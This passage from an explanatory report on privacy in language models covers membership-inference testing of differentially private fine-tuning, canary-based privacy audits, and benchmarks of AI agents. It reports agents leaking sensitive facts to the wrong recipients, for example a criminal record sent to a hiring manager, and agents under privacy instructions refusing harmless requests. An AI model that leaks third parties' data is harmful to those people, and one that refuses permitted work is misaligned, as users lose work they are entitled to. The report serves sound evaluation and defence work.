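This mistake understates the benefit of private training. Measured against 60%, the attacker's gain fell from 25.8 percentage points to 0.2 at ε = 8, a reduction of 99%. AUROC, which does not depend on the mix of members and non-members, supports the same conclusion. With 300 members and 200 non-members, chance alone would move AUROC by about 0.026 in either direction, so a value of 0.515 is indistinguishable from guessing.

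Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. They attacked systems that look up documents before answering, using samples in which 80% of the documents were members. They found that the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was unreliable because their classifier called nearly everything a member, and always answering "member" on such a sample gives an F1 of 0.89. So they relied mainly on AUROC and a related measure.

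Reporting only the share of members caught would be no better. In *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), an attack on 150 pairs of image models correctly flagged 104 of the 150 models trained with a particular image, but it also wrongly flagged 100 of the 150 trained without that image. Its accuracy across both groups was 51%.

Mivule sets the acceptable advantage at 0.10 or less. The three private models have advantages of 0.102, 0.104 and 0.106, all above that limit, yet Mivule writes that they land "squarely in the green acceptable zone". The excess is only one to three records out of 500, which could easily be chance. But if the gate passes models that are slightly over the limit, its actual threshold is higher than the stated one.

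Following the loop exactly would also have produced no model. At ε = 8 the advantage is too high, so the team lowers ε to 2, where the advantage is slightly higher, and then to 0.5, where it is higher again, so the team never reaches the utility test. Lowering ε further is unlikely to help. The constant guess already scores exactly 0.10, so an attacker who picks the loss cut-off with the best accuracy on these 500 records will always have an advantage of at least 0.10, even against a model that has learned nothing.

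Even with a balanced test, the loop could run forever. A model might fail on privacy at ε = 4 and on utility at ε = 3, and the procedure has no rule for when to give up. If a team retrains and retests often enough, a bad model may also pass by chance, because the accuracy of an attack on 500 records varies randomly by about 2 percentage points.

### Utility on the wrong text

A hospital would fine-tune a model on patient records to make it better at medical work, but the 50 general sentences measure how much of its earlier ability the model kept. That is useful to know, but a model that had learned nothing from the records might do just as well. Mivule doesn't report the perplexity of the original DistilGPT-2, so the private models may have scored about 120 mainly because they had changed less.

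The results also give a rough estimate of how well each model predicts new patient records. Adding the gap in loss to the training loss gives the approximate loss on the 200 records left out of training. Converted to perplexity, this is about 1.6 for the normal model, 2.9 at ε = 8, 17 at ε = 2 and 450 at ε = 0.5. These figures are inexact because the training loss is an average over the last pass, but the order of the models is unlikely to change. The normal model probably predicted patient records best, and stronger privacy made the others much worse at it.

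So the experiment does not show that privacy and utility improved together, except on general text. It also lacks a fair competitor. The normal model's training loss was already down to 0.29 after two passes, and stopping there might have preserved more of its general ability without any noise. (It would not have provided a privacy guarantee.)

Mivule also writes that ε = 8 preserves 50% more utility than ε = 0.5, but the 50% is the improvement over the normal model. The two private settings differ in perplexity by about 2% on the general sentences, while the estimated difference on patient records is very large. A team using the general sentences to choose ε would have almost no reason to prefer one setting to another.

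### What an unsuccessful attack can establish

The attack had similar results at all three values of ε, and Mivule concludes that ε = 8 protects the records about as well as ε = 0.5. This would follow if no attack could do better than this one. Mivule describes attack success rates as "empirical upper bounds", but they are lower bounds on leakage. If one attack is right 60% of the time, the best attack is right at least that often, and may be right far more.

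The experiment used a simple attack based only on the loss on each record, without allowing for some records being easier to predict than others. The gap in loss is almost the same at ε = 8 and ε = 0.5, despite very different amounts of noise. The 300 members may have happened to be slightly easier records, which a comparison with the original model would have revealed.

The formal guarantees differ much more than the attack results. The table gives the highest possible accuracy of a guess about one record, starting from even odds. The middle column uses only ε and δ. The last column uses a common approximation for DP-SGD that treats the whole training run as a single release with Gaussian noise.

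| ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵ | Limit from ε and δ alone | Approximate limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% |

At ε = 8, the approximation gives 80%, which is more reassuring than the stated guarantee but still far above the 53% at ε = 0.5.

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) recommends choosing an acceptable attack risk and calculating the noise directly from it. Teams usually choose ε and δ first and then work out the attack risk, which leads them to add more noise than they need. The recommended method would suit LLM-CEG, whose privacy threshold is already an attack risk. The team would get a limit that holds for every attack of that type, not just the one it tried, and would not have to train a model to find the right amount of noise.

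### The cost of training again

Suppose a hospital runs the loop on real records and trains at ε = 8, then 2, then 0.5. It publishes the last model and reports ε = 0.5 in the audit. But training the first two models also used the patients' data, and their results affected what the hospital did next. Simply adding the three budgets gives a total of ε = 10.5.

Even that total leaves out the attack, which compares the model's losses on real members with its losses on other records. The attack's result decides whether the loop continues, and nobody adds noise to it, so strictly speaking the whole process has no guaranteed ε. The utility test doesn't have this problem because it uses only 50 public sentences.

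*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) observes that developers often ignore the privacy loss from tuning. It gives an example in which tuning and then publishing only the best model loses substantially more privacy than training once, and almost as much as the general theory predicts. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) finds that counting the tuning could double or triple ε, and suggests that developers report ε both with and without tuning.

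Doubling the privacy loss is much better than adding up the losses from dozens of runs. To limit the loss this way, the developer has to choose the number of training runs at random and publish only the best result. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, says that under some procedures of this kind the privacy loss grows only slowly with the number of runs. It also warns that private tuning is "in its infancy".

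Those methods assume the same ε for every run, whereas LLM-CEG changes ε each time. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*. They note that organisations often start with the utility they need and then ask how much privacy they must give up to reach it. The obvious method is to start with a small ε and keep doubling it until the result is good enough. If the smallest sufficient ε is 4.1, the team trains at 1, 2, 4 and 8, for a total ε of 15. In the worst case, the total is four times the smallest sufficient ε.

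The algorithm from Ghazi and colleagues runs several candidates a random number of times and selects the best output. The privacy loss is roughly twice the ε of the selected candidate, even if candidates with a larger ε also ran. Because the loss depends on which candidate is selected, a hospital that needs a limit in advance has to cap the ε of every candidate. For a total ε of at most 2, for example, each candidate could have an ε of at most about 1. The check on whether a candidate is useful enough must also be differentially private if it uses sensitive data.

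Tuning without the private records uses the least privacy budget. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones, point out that calculating settings from the architecture and the privacy parameters uses none. The privacy loss from any search that uses the private data has to be added to the loss from the final training run. A hospital could do most of its tuning on invented records like Mivule's.

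### Auditing a claimed ε

A privacy audit also uses membership inference, but to test the value of ε that a developer claims. The auditor looks for an attack that would be impossible if the claim were true. Finding one disproves the claim, but the claim could still be false if the auditor doesn't find one.

The reasoning uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, every attack must satisfy

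(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this to test a new training method, Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with ε = 0.21, a far better combination of accuracy and privacy than earlier methods had achieved. At that ε, an attack's true-positive rate for identifying members of the training set can be at most about 1.23 times its false-positive rate (ignoring δ).

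Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled a digit image and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, then guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. That guess was right for 4,922 models trained with the image and wrong for 174 trained without it.

To allow for chance, they used cautious limits for both rates: at least 4.491% for the first and at most 0.274% for the second. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio is 16.4, so ε must be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21. A programming error had made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The developers acknowledged the error. Correcting it significantly reduced the model's accuracy, so the unusually good utility result had come from the missing privacy protection.

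Tramèr and colleagues chose both the image and the cut-off of 2.64 using separate models, which they then threw away. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They also stress that failing to find the error with this image would not have confirmed the guarantee, which has to hold for every possible example.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Training 1,000 copies of a large language model for an audit is impractical, but in 2023 Thomas Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many examples, called canaries, and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included. Too many correct guesses are strong evidence that the claimed ε is too low.

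These audits originally measured much less leakage than the theory allowed. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results close to the theoretical limit for several private algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves audits in which the auditor can observe every step of training, by combining evidence from the canaries over the whole run.

Audits with access only to the finished model remain much weaker. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports audits of image models trained at ε values from 1 to 8. In several tests with randomly chosen canaries, the measured lower limit on ε stayed below 0.5 at every setting. Better canaries often raised it, sometimes severalfold, even though the models' privacy protection was unchanged. A low score from an attack like Mivule's may likewise be due more to a weak attack than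 to a well-protected model.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited GPT-2 language models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron at ε = 4 and 8. The measured limit was mostly above 1 when the whole model was trained, but not always when only a small add-on was trained. The study compared different training settings at the same ε because models with the same formal guarantee can leak different amounts in practice. Mivule makes the same good argument for reporting attack results alongside ε.

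Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, propose better canaries for language models. They turn up a model's randomness and have it invent examples in the style of the private data, so that the text is unusual but still readable. They include 3,000 canaries in training and hold out another 3,000. For each canary, they measure how much more likely fine-tuning made the text, which corrects for text that was already easy to predict.

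Because the canaries contain nobody's data, developers can read them freely and attack them without using any privacy budget. They can also insert some of them several times to see how repetition affects leakage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend including canaries in the final model's training run, so the audit covers the model people will use.

Using equal numbers of members and non-members removes the base-rate problem, and the groups are large enough for a more useful measure, the number of members the attack catches at a low false-alarm rate. With 3,000 held-out canaries, an auditor can set that rate at 1%, which allows 30 false alarms. In Mivule's test, 1% of the non-members would be only two records.

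### Mistakes in the audits and the software

An audit can also exaggerate leakage. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several cut-offs on their test results and report only the one that gives the highest ε. In simulations where the true answer was known, audits that should have been wrong at most 5% of the time were wrong up to 19.4% of the time.

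They then recalculated the results of earlier audits. Where the original auditors had chosen the cut-off in this way, valid limits were 5% to 93% lower. In the most extreme case, for an image model trained at ε = 1, the average limit fell from 0.54 to 0.04. The problem affects how certain the auditors can be but doesn't affect whether their attacks work.

Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold selection as a reasonable default. The auditor divides the results into, say, five parts, uses each part in turn to choose a cut-off, tests it on the other four, and applies a stricter confidence level to allow for the five attempts. The auditor must commit to this method before seeing the scores. Mitchell and colleagues use the same canaries to choose their cut-off and calculate their leakage figure, so the figure is better treated as an estimate than as a certified minimum.

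Inspecting the software can take much less work than attacking its output. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a private algorithm twice with the same random numbers, on two data sets that differ in one record. During the second run, the tool replays the noisy results from the first. If anything that should not depend on the data still changes, private information has leaked without the protection of the noise. The tool also checks whether one record can change a calculation by more than the program allows for.

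The researchers examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One program applied two private calculations to the same column but counted the privacy budget for only one, so the actual privacy loss was twice the reported ε. Another library underestimated the maximum influence of one record. They found no violations in JAX-Privacy, the library behind VaultGemma, but they warn that this does not prove it is correct.

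One of the violations was in Opacus, the library Mivule used. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of training records, which can reveal whether a particular record is present. Cebere and colleagues write that the leak shrinks as the data set grows, but that it counts as a violation when the data set is small. Mivule's data set had only 300 records, so the reported values of ε may not hold exactly.

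*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises people who have to judge claims of differential privacy. It describes common "privacy hazards" that arise when developers implement the mathematics.

### A better gate

The basic idea of LLM-CEG is sound. It sets one threshold for privacy and another for utility, and a model should be released only if it meets both. The gate below keeps that idea and corrects the faults. It uses invented numbers for a case in which the hospital wants to fine-tune its chatbot's model on the records of 100,000 patients.

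| Fault in LLM-CEG | Replacement |
|---|---|
| An attack result is the only privacy threshold | The whole process, including tuning, has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 10⁻⁶ for everything from one patient |
| Nobody tests whether the claimed ε is correct | Someone outside the team checks the software and audits the training; any measured lower limit above the claimed ε blocks the release |
| 60% of the test records are members | The test uses 3,000 invented patients in the training data and 3,000 outside it |
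| Average accuracy can hide a few serious leaks | With 1% false alarms, the attack catches at most 3% of the included patients, after allowing for chance |
| The attacker may choose the cut-off on the test results | The auditor fixes the selection method before seeing any scores |
| Utility is measured on general sentences | Two pharmacists judge at least 95% of 500 medical answers correct and none dangerous |
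| The utility comparison omits the original model | The fine-tuned model must also answer clearly more questions correctly than the original |
| The loop can continue forever | The hospital fixes the candidates and the selection procedure in advance, and does not retest a model that fails |

The 3% limit is stricter than the guarantee. At ε = 2, an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate could identify up to about 7.4% of the included patients. A result clearly above 7.4% would mean that the software or the privacy accounting was wrong. A result between 3% and 7.4% would be consistent with the guarantee but exceed the hospital's limit.

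The comparison with the original model matters for data minimisation. If the original answers the pharmacists' questions just as well, the hospital has no reason to train on patient records and can keep the existing arrangement, in which the chatbot looks up only the logged-in patient's record.

Mivule's models would almost certainly all fail. The normal model has no privacy guarantee. Even with the selection method of Ghazi and colleagues, the total privacy loss would be about 16 for choosing the model at ε = 8 and about 4 for the one at ε = 2, both over the limit. Choosing the model at ε = 0.5 would bring the total to about 1, which is within the limit, but its estimated perplexity on patient records is 450, so it would almost certainly fail the pharmacists' test.

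## Testing what AI assistants and agents disclose

The gate proposed for the hospital's chatbot mostly looks for leaks from training data. An AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as email and a calendar, can also leak things it has only just read. Suppose Ann's assistant reads a letter from her clinic and then emails her employer to move a meeting. If the email mentions her diagnosis, it violates her privacy, even if the developer trained the model at ε = 2. That guarantee covers only the training data, whereas the letter reaches the model later, as input. (A similar limit on the input would stop the assistant from summarising the letter.)

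To meet the privacy requirement, an agent must disclose information only in ways that suit the recipient and purpose, in line with contextual integrity. Utility means task success, which in this example is whether the agent moved the meeting.

The tests below belong to the verification stage. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft, Google and several universities ran them, mostly on other companies' models, and used language models for most of the scoring.

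### Data minimisation by web agents

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, gives an AI agent 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and GitLab, where programmers share code. Each task comes with a chat, email or note containing the information the agent needs and some sensitive facts it doesn't. In one task, the agent must approve a code change after reading a conversation that also mentions a colleague's upcoming absence. A program checks whether the website ends up in the right state, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent revealed any of the unnecessary facts.

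The models are now old, but the comparison of protections is still useful. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Protection | Tasks completed | Tasks without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 63.8% |
| Another model filters the data first | 42.7% | 85.8% |
| A model checks the output | 41.5% | 85.4% |
| Privacy instructions with worked examples | 41.5% | 91.5% |

The instructions reduced task completion mostly because agents refused harmless requests, such as commenting on a post.

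Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that asking a model whether it may share a fact overstates how well it protects privacy when acting as an agent. For GPT-4o, they report 91.5% when asked and 63.8% when acting. But the paper seems to have mistakenly used the agents' task-completion rates in place of their privacy scores, since all five figures match those rates exactly. With the privacy scores from the main results, the gap almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo (77% when asked, 75% when acting), and the two Llama models score higher when acting (88% each) than when asked (75% and 82%). The conclusion therefore holds clearly for only two of the five models.

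### Counting the tasks that succeed without a leak

Many studies report task success and leaks separately. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and leaks something in 30. If all 30 leaks happen in completed tasks, only 50 tasks succeed without a leak. If all 20 failed tasks leak, only 10 of the completed ones do, and 70 succeed without a leak. In general, if S% of tasks succeed and L% leak, the share J that succeeds without a leak lies in this range:

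max(0, S − L) ≤ J ≤ min(S, 100 − L)

A hospital that requires 60 successful tasks without a leak could not tell from the two totals whether this agent passes. It would have to score each task on both measures and count the tasks that pass both.

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model recognised information as sensitive 98% of the time but still disclosed it in 33% of cases. When it did disclose the information, its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker therefore has the model list every information flow before it replies, including the recipient, the person the information is about and the terms of sharing. The model then judges whether each flow is acceptable, and leaves out or generalises whatever it rejects.

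On 493 cases, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%, while average helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. Wang and colleagues also report the leak rate among helpful replies, which fell from 33.6% to 9.2%. This is a better measure because an agent can't improve it just by sending nothing, but it doesn't include how many replies were helpful. The paper's formula counts a reply as helpful only if it scores 3, and an average of 2.45 is possible with anywhere from 45% to 82% of replies scoring 3. The share of cases with a helpful reply and no leak was therefore between 41% and 74% with PrivacyChecker, and between 46% and 60% without it. That share probably rose, but it can't be confirmed from these averages.

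*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on job candidates. GPT-6 Astra included a note from a background check about one candidate's criminal record, which the manager was not supposed to receive.

The table shows 7 of the 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The last column applies the formula above.

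| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak | Completed without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 64.6–67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 58.5–63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 53.1–56.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 51.9–55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 16.1–20.7% |
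| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 9.8–11.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 4.6–5.6% |

The ranges are narrow because the agents completed nearly every task. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a company has to test the whole product and not just the model.

These leak rates don't represent ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage leaks, for example by asking for the source's exact wording, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. But a single run can miss leaks. When Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code repeated each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5% to 46.0%.

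*CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, found that conveying more of the necessary content was correlated with leaking more (correlation of 0.40). This seems to be only a tendency, since agents in the table with nearly equal task success had very different leak rates.

### Leaks over a series of tasks

Google's PrivacyBench counts joint success on privacy and utility. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) built 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, 5,873 tasks in all. New emails, notes and calendar entries arrive between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the agent can complete every task without telling anyone else. For example, someone who looks after the user's plants needs the door code and the care guide, but not the other private facts in the mailbox.

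When the agents had no special protection, 86–92% of their leaks happened in tasks they completed successfully. If 90% of the leaks in the 100-task example happened in successful tasks, 53 tasks would succeed without a leak, which is close to the lowest number possible.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks but in only 52.9% of whole sequences, close to the 51% expected if each of six tasks carried an independent risk (0.895⁶). An assistant that handles a user's mail all day does far more than six tasks, so it would probably be more likely to leak something.

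The PrivacyFlow defence makes a model plan before it acts. The planner lists each piece of information, where it came from and who would receive it. It then considers what recipients could infer by combining the information with what they already know, and approves, revises or blocks the plan, or asks the user. The next table gives the share of sequences with no leaks at two levels of utility, without and with PrivacyFlow.

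| Model | Average utility of at least 0.5 | Full utility on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 46.1% → 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.4% → 74.9% | 21.1% → 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2% → 69.9% | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 67.8% | 32.9% → 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.5% → 62.4% | 9.5% → 12.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.9% → 55.8% | 7.7% → 15.4% |

With the defence, all six models improve greatly on the lenient measure, but on the strict one Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changes and GPT-5.4 gets worse. Joint scoring still requires choosing a utility threshold, and here that choice determines whether a team using GPT-5.4 should adopt the defence.

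Much of the utility lost with PrivacyFlow seems avoidable without giving up privacy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow prevented 382 leaks and introduced 57. It also introduced 240 task failures and fixed 73. Of the new failures, 201 came in tasks where the agent leaked nothing with or without the defence. Most of these happened because the plan left out details the task needed. Better planning might recover those tasks without causing more leaks.

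### Where controls sit and what they cost

Developers can put privacy controls at several points in an agent. The figures below come from AgentDAM with GPT-4o and from PrivacyBench. Drawbacks listed without figures are inferences from how the controls work.

| Position | What the control does | Cost in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Another model removes data the task doesn't need | AgentDAM: completion fell from 45.5% to 42.7% |
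| In the instructions | The developer tells the agent to protect privacy | AgentDAM: 45.5% to 41.5%. PrivacyBench: average utility of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.85 to 0.76 |
| In planning | PrivacyFlow checks the plan before the agent acts | PrivacyBench: 0.97 to 0.94 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.90 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V3.2 |
| In tool permissions | Software blocks certain sources or recipients | The agent fails at tasks that need them |
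| In memory | The assistant stores less, or retrieves only what suits the task | Users have to repeat themselves |
| Before output | Another model checks what the agent is about to send | AgentDAM: 45.5% to 41.5% |

Instructions worked well in AgentDAM but not in PrivacyBench, where they left Claude Sonnet 4.6's leaks unchanged and slightly increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's. This may be because AgentDAM's instructions listed types of sensitive data and included worked examples. It may also be because AgentDAM's sensitive facts were unnecessary no matter who might read them, whereas in PrivacyBench the agent had to work out what each recipient was allowed to know.

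Wang and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker in three positions on 150 cases with live email and notes. The leak rate was 26.3% without the check, 8.0% with it in the agent's standing instructions, 8.7% with it inside the email tool, and 5.3% with it in a separate tool that had to approve each message. Having the check seems to matter more than where it is placed, because the best and worst positions differed by only five cases, and the separate tool did worst when a second agent made the requests.

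Software can enforce tool permissions even if the model misjudges a situation. Some systems attach confidentiality labels to data and block any flow that violates them. But someone has to assign the labels, and in PrivacyBench the agent has to infer the right recipients from the social situation. Telling an agent to use as little data as possible is a weaker protection. *GapLeak* (2026) finds that such instructions only partly reduce disclosure, because the agent can still reach the sensitive sources, and that they also lower task success.

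An assistant's memory can carry information from one setting into another. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review agent failures in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* and give the example of an assistant that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session. They propose a lifecycle framework for agents with a decision gate in each phase, but have not yet tested it. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, Schneier (2026) discusses CIMemories, a test that gives an assistant more than 100 facts about each invented user and checks whether it uses them only where they fit the task. Deleting all the facts would protect privacy, but the assistant could then no longer use them for tasks where they are relevant.

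Developers can also train the model itself to judge what to disclose. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) describes training with only about 700 invented examples and reports substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures with no loss of task performance.

Asking the user is another option. If user-approved disclosures count as acceptable, the lenient joint score of GPT-5.4 with PrivacyFlow rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the model asked in 89% of tasks, so the user would be doing much of the assistant's job. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 25% of tasks, and its score rose from 67.8% to 79.9%. In both cases, the "user" was another language model that accepted most plans. Real people might object more often, or might start approving plans without reading them.

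### Redacting prompts

People may also want to limit what they tell the AI company. A program on their device can remove or replace details in a prompt before sending it. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) find that the right redaction depends on what the user is trying to do.

Researchers took 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer them with and without each statement. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, scored the results. When the user wanted a task carried out, removing information about social relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. In personal conversations, removing health information lowered the score by 5.78. A filter that always removes health data would therefore make answers considerably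 worse in personal conversations but not in task requests.

Replacing a detail with an invented one can be less safe than removing it. For health information in task requests, replacement scored 14 points worse than removal, probably because the model relied on the false detail. In personal conversations, replacement did slightly better, since the model could still respond with sympathy. Sometimes neither method works, as with the ibuprofen question, where a safe answer depends on the patient's real kidney function.

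The reward model's points have no natural meaning. Gains as small as 0.19 may be due to chance, but the large differences are more convincing. Liu and colleagues also found that sensitive details overlap, so removing the word "student" does little to protect privacy if the prompt still mentions studying.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, go further and argue that no single framework for prompt privacy can do everything people want. They name five desirable properties: guaranteed protection, good answers, low cost and delay, adaptability to different fields, and ease of use. Three imagined users show how these conflict:

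- Avery wants a quick draft of a marathon training plan, will check the facts independently, and worries about targeted advertising.
- Sasha summarises confidential documents at work and needs strong protection and accurate answers. The employer pays for the computing.
- Tao, who is not a native English speaker, wants fast help with casual emails and cares less about guarantees.

The strong protection that suits Sasha would probably be too slow for Tao. Removing names is fast and easy to understand, but attackers can often infer the missing details from the rest of the text.

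Developers mostly ignore these differences, according to the review. Of 31 research papers on prompt privacy, more than three quarters proposed methods for every use of a language model, and more than half did not discuss their limits. All 11 publicly available tools were designed for general chatbot use. Ganesh and colleagues recommend building language models into products with a specific purpose, testing privacy tools in specific contexts, and teaching users more about privacy.

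Their case against one fixed rule for every prompt is strong, but it is weaker against a program that chooses a method for each prompt, because they point to tensions between the properties and do not prove that such a program is impossible. Liu and colleagues built a small local model that adapts its redactions to the user's intent and can favour either privacy or utility. But such a program still has to identify whom the user is worried about, and Avery and Sasha could type the same sentence with different worries.

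### Household robots

A robot has to make similar decisions as it moves around a home. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on robots and other AI with a physical body, that designers can't protect privacy separately at each stage. A robot might blur every face its camera records but still keep a movement log showing frequent trips to fetch medicine for tremors. Anyone who read the log could infer that the owner has Parkinson's disease.

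Their proposed framework, SPINE, makes privacy a control signal. The robot assigns its situation one of four levels, and that level changes how it interprets instructions, sees, plans and moves:

- **L1, public**, such as a park: it uses full camera images and cloud models, and takes the shortest route.
- **L2, internal**, such as an office corridor: it hides faces but keeps the layout of the space.
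- **L3, confidential**, such as a private office: it processes data locally, masks irrelevant objects and makes detours around private areas.
- **L4, restricted**, such as a bathroom: it processes commands only on the device and deletes its working data afterwards. It may also switch off the camera or abandon the task.

If any stage requires a higher level, the whole robot moves to that level until the reason no longer applies or someone has reviewed it. A tester could place a medical letter on a desk and check whether every stage moves to the higher level.

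Fan and colleagues expect utility to fall unevenly as privacy protection gets stronger. Slightly blurred images may still contain everything a robot needs to navigate, while somewhat stronger blurring could remove a landmark and make it fail. A team should therefore test utility at each level of protection instead of assuming a steady decline. The case studies by Fan and colleagues are preliminary and use navigation as a test case.

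The paper's classification of L1 as outside the GDPR is also debatable, because a company's robot that films recognisable people in a park and sends the images to the cloud would normally be processing personal data. The levels can also be hard to apply in practice, since a robot may need its camera to detect that it has entered a bathroom.

### Who decides what counts as a leak

Every leak rate depends on a judgment about what the agent should have kept private. In AgentDAM, human annotators chose the facts that were irrelevant to each task. In PrivacyBench, Google's models generated the scenarios and specified who could know each fact, and another Google model graded the results. Staab and colleagues checked outputs by hand but acknowledge that biases may remain.

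Guo and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure, in which they drew protected information from a fixed list of 39 types and had a language model check each case against a privacy law. The model also judged each disclosure while playing three characters: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one mostly unconcerned. It answered three times as each character, and the researchers kept an item only if all three characters agreed that sharing it was wrong. This should remove many disputed cases, although the agreement is among characters played by one model, not among real people.

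A human annotator checked 50 tasks and agreed with 94.3% of the 157 items marked as protected. The annotator thought hotel staff could appropriately receive some personal preferences to offer better service, and that a scholarship committee might need a detailed academic record. Personal preferences were also among the information agents leaked most, at 84.7% on average, compared with 17.1% for credit card details. Some of that difference may reflect disagreement about whether preferences should be protected, whereas disclosing the applicant's criminal record to the hiring manager was probably a much clearer violation.

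Mistakes in the test can matter too. Staab and colleagues examined 91 privacy failures of PrivacyFlow on PrivacyLens, an older test also used to evaluate PrivacyChecker. They attributed only 47 to the agent and the rest to faulty test cases, marking errors or highly ambiguous situations. Before blocking a release because of such a test, a hospital should have people read the failures and a sample of the passes, since a marker can also miss leaks.

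Patients, staff and relatives may reasonably disagree about what an agent should pass on, so the hospital would need labels from all three groups. Asking the user for permission isn't enough because, as with Recall, the user can't consent for the other people whose messages the system reads.

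## Deciding on release: Meta's privacy review and the European test for AI models

A hospital that has tested its agent for leaks still has to decide whether the results are good enough for release. Most companies make that decision under internal rules that their managers can change. Meta, which owns Facebook, has less freedom because a US government order requires it to review privacy before each launch, and European law requires an assessment before high-risk uses of personal data.

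The US order governing Meta and the European rules for AI models both apply before release, and neither contains a numerical threshold. The US order treats privacy as protecting users' information from unauthorised access, collection, use, destruction or disclosure, and it has no measure of utility. The European test is how likely a model is to reveal someone's data and, in some cases, whether the model needed that data to be useful. Company staff make the first check under both systems. In the United States, an outside assessor then examines Meta's work, while in Europe regulators can examine any company's.

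### What the Facebook order requires

Facebook had been under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, since 2012. In 2019 the US government accused it of breaking that order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules, without admitting the allegations. The FTC (2020) explains that it could not amend the 2012 order until a federal court entered the settlement, which happened on 23 April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) followed four days later and runs for at least 20 years.

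Before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice, Meta must review the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. It must record the safeguards and the decision, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. If the risk is material, as with a completely new product, a product for minors or one that uses health data, Meta must also write a Privacy Review Statement.

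The table shows what the statement might contain for an imaginary feature that sorts the photos on a phone into albums.

| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The data, and how Meta will use, keep and share it | The feature copies new photos to Meta's servers and keeps them for 30 days |
| Notice and consent | A screen explains this before the first scan, and the user has to agree |
| Risks | Photos may show prescriptions, or people who never agreed to the scan |
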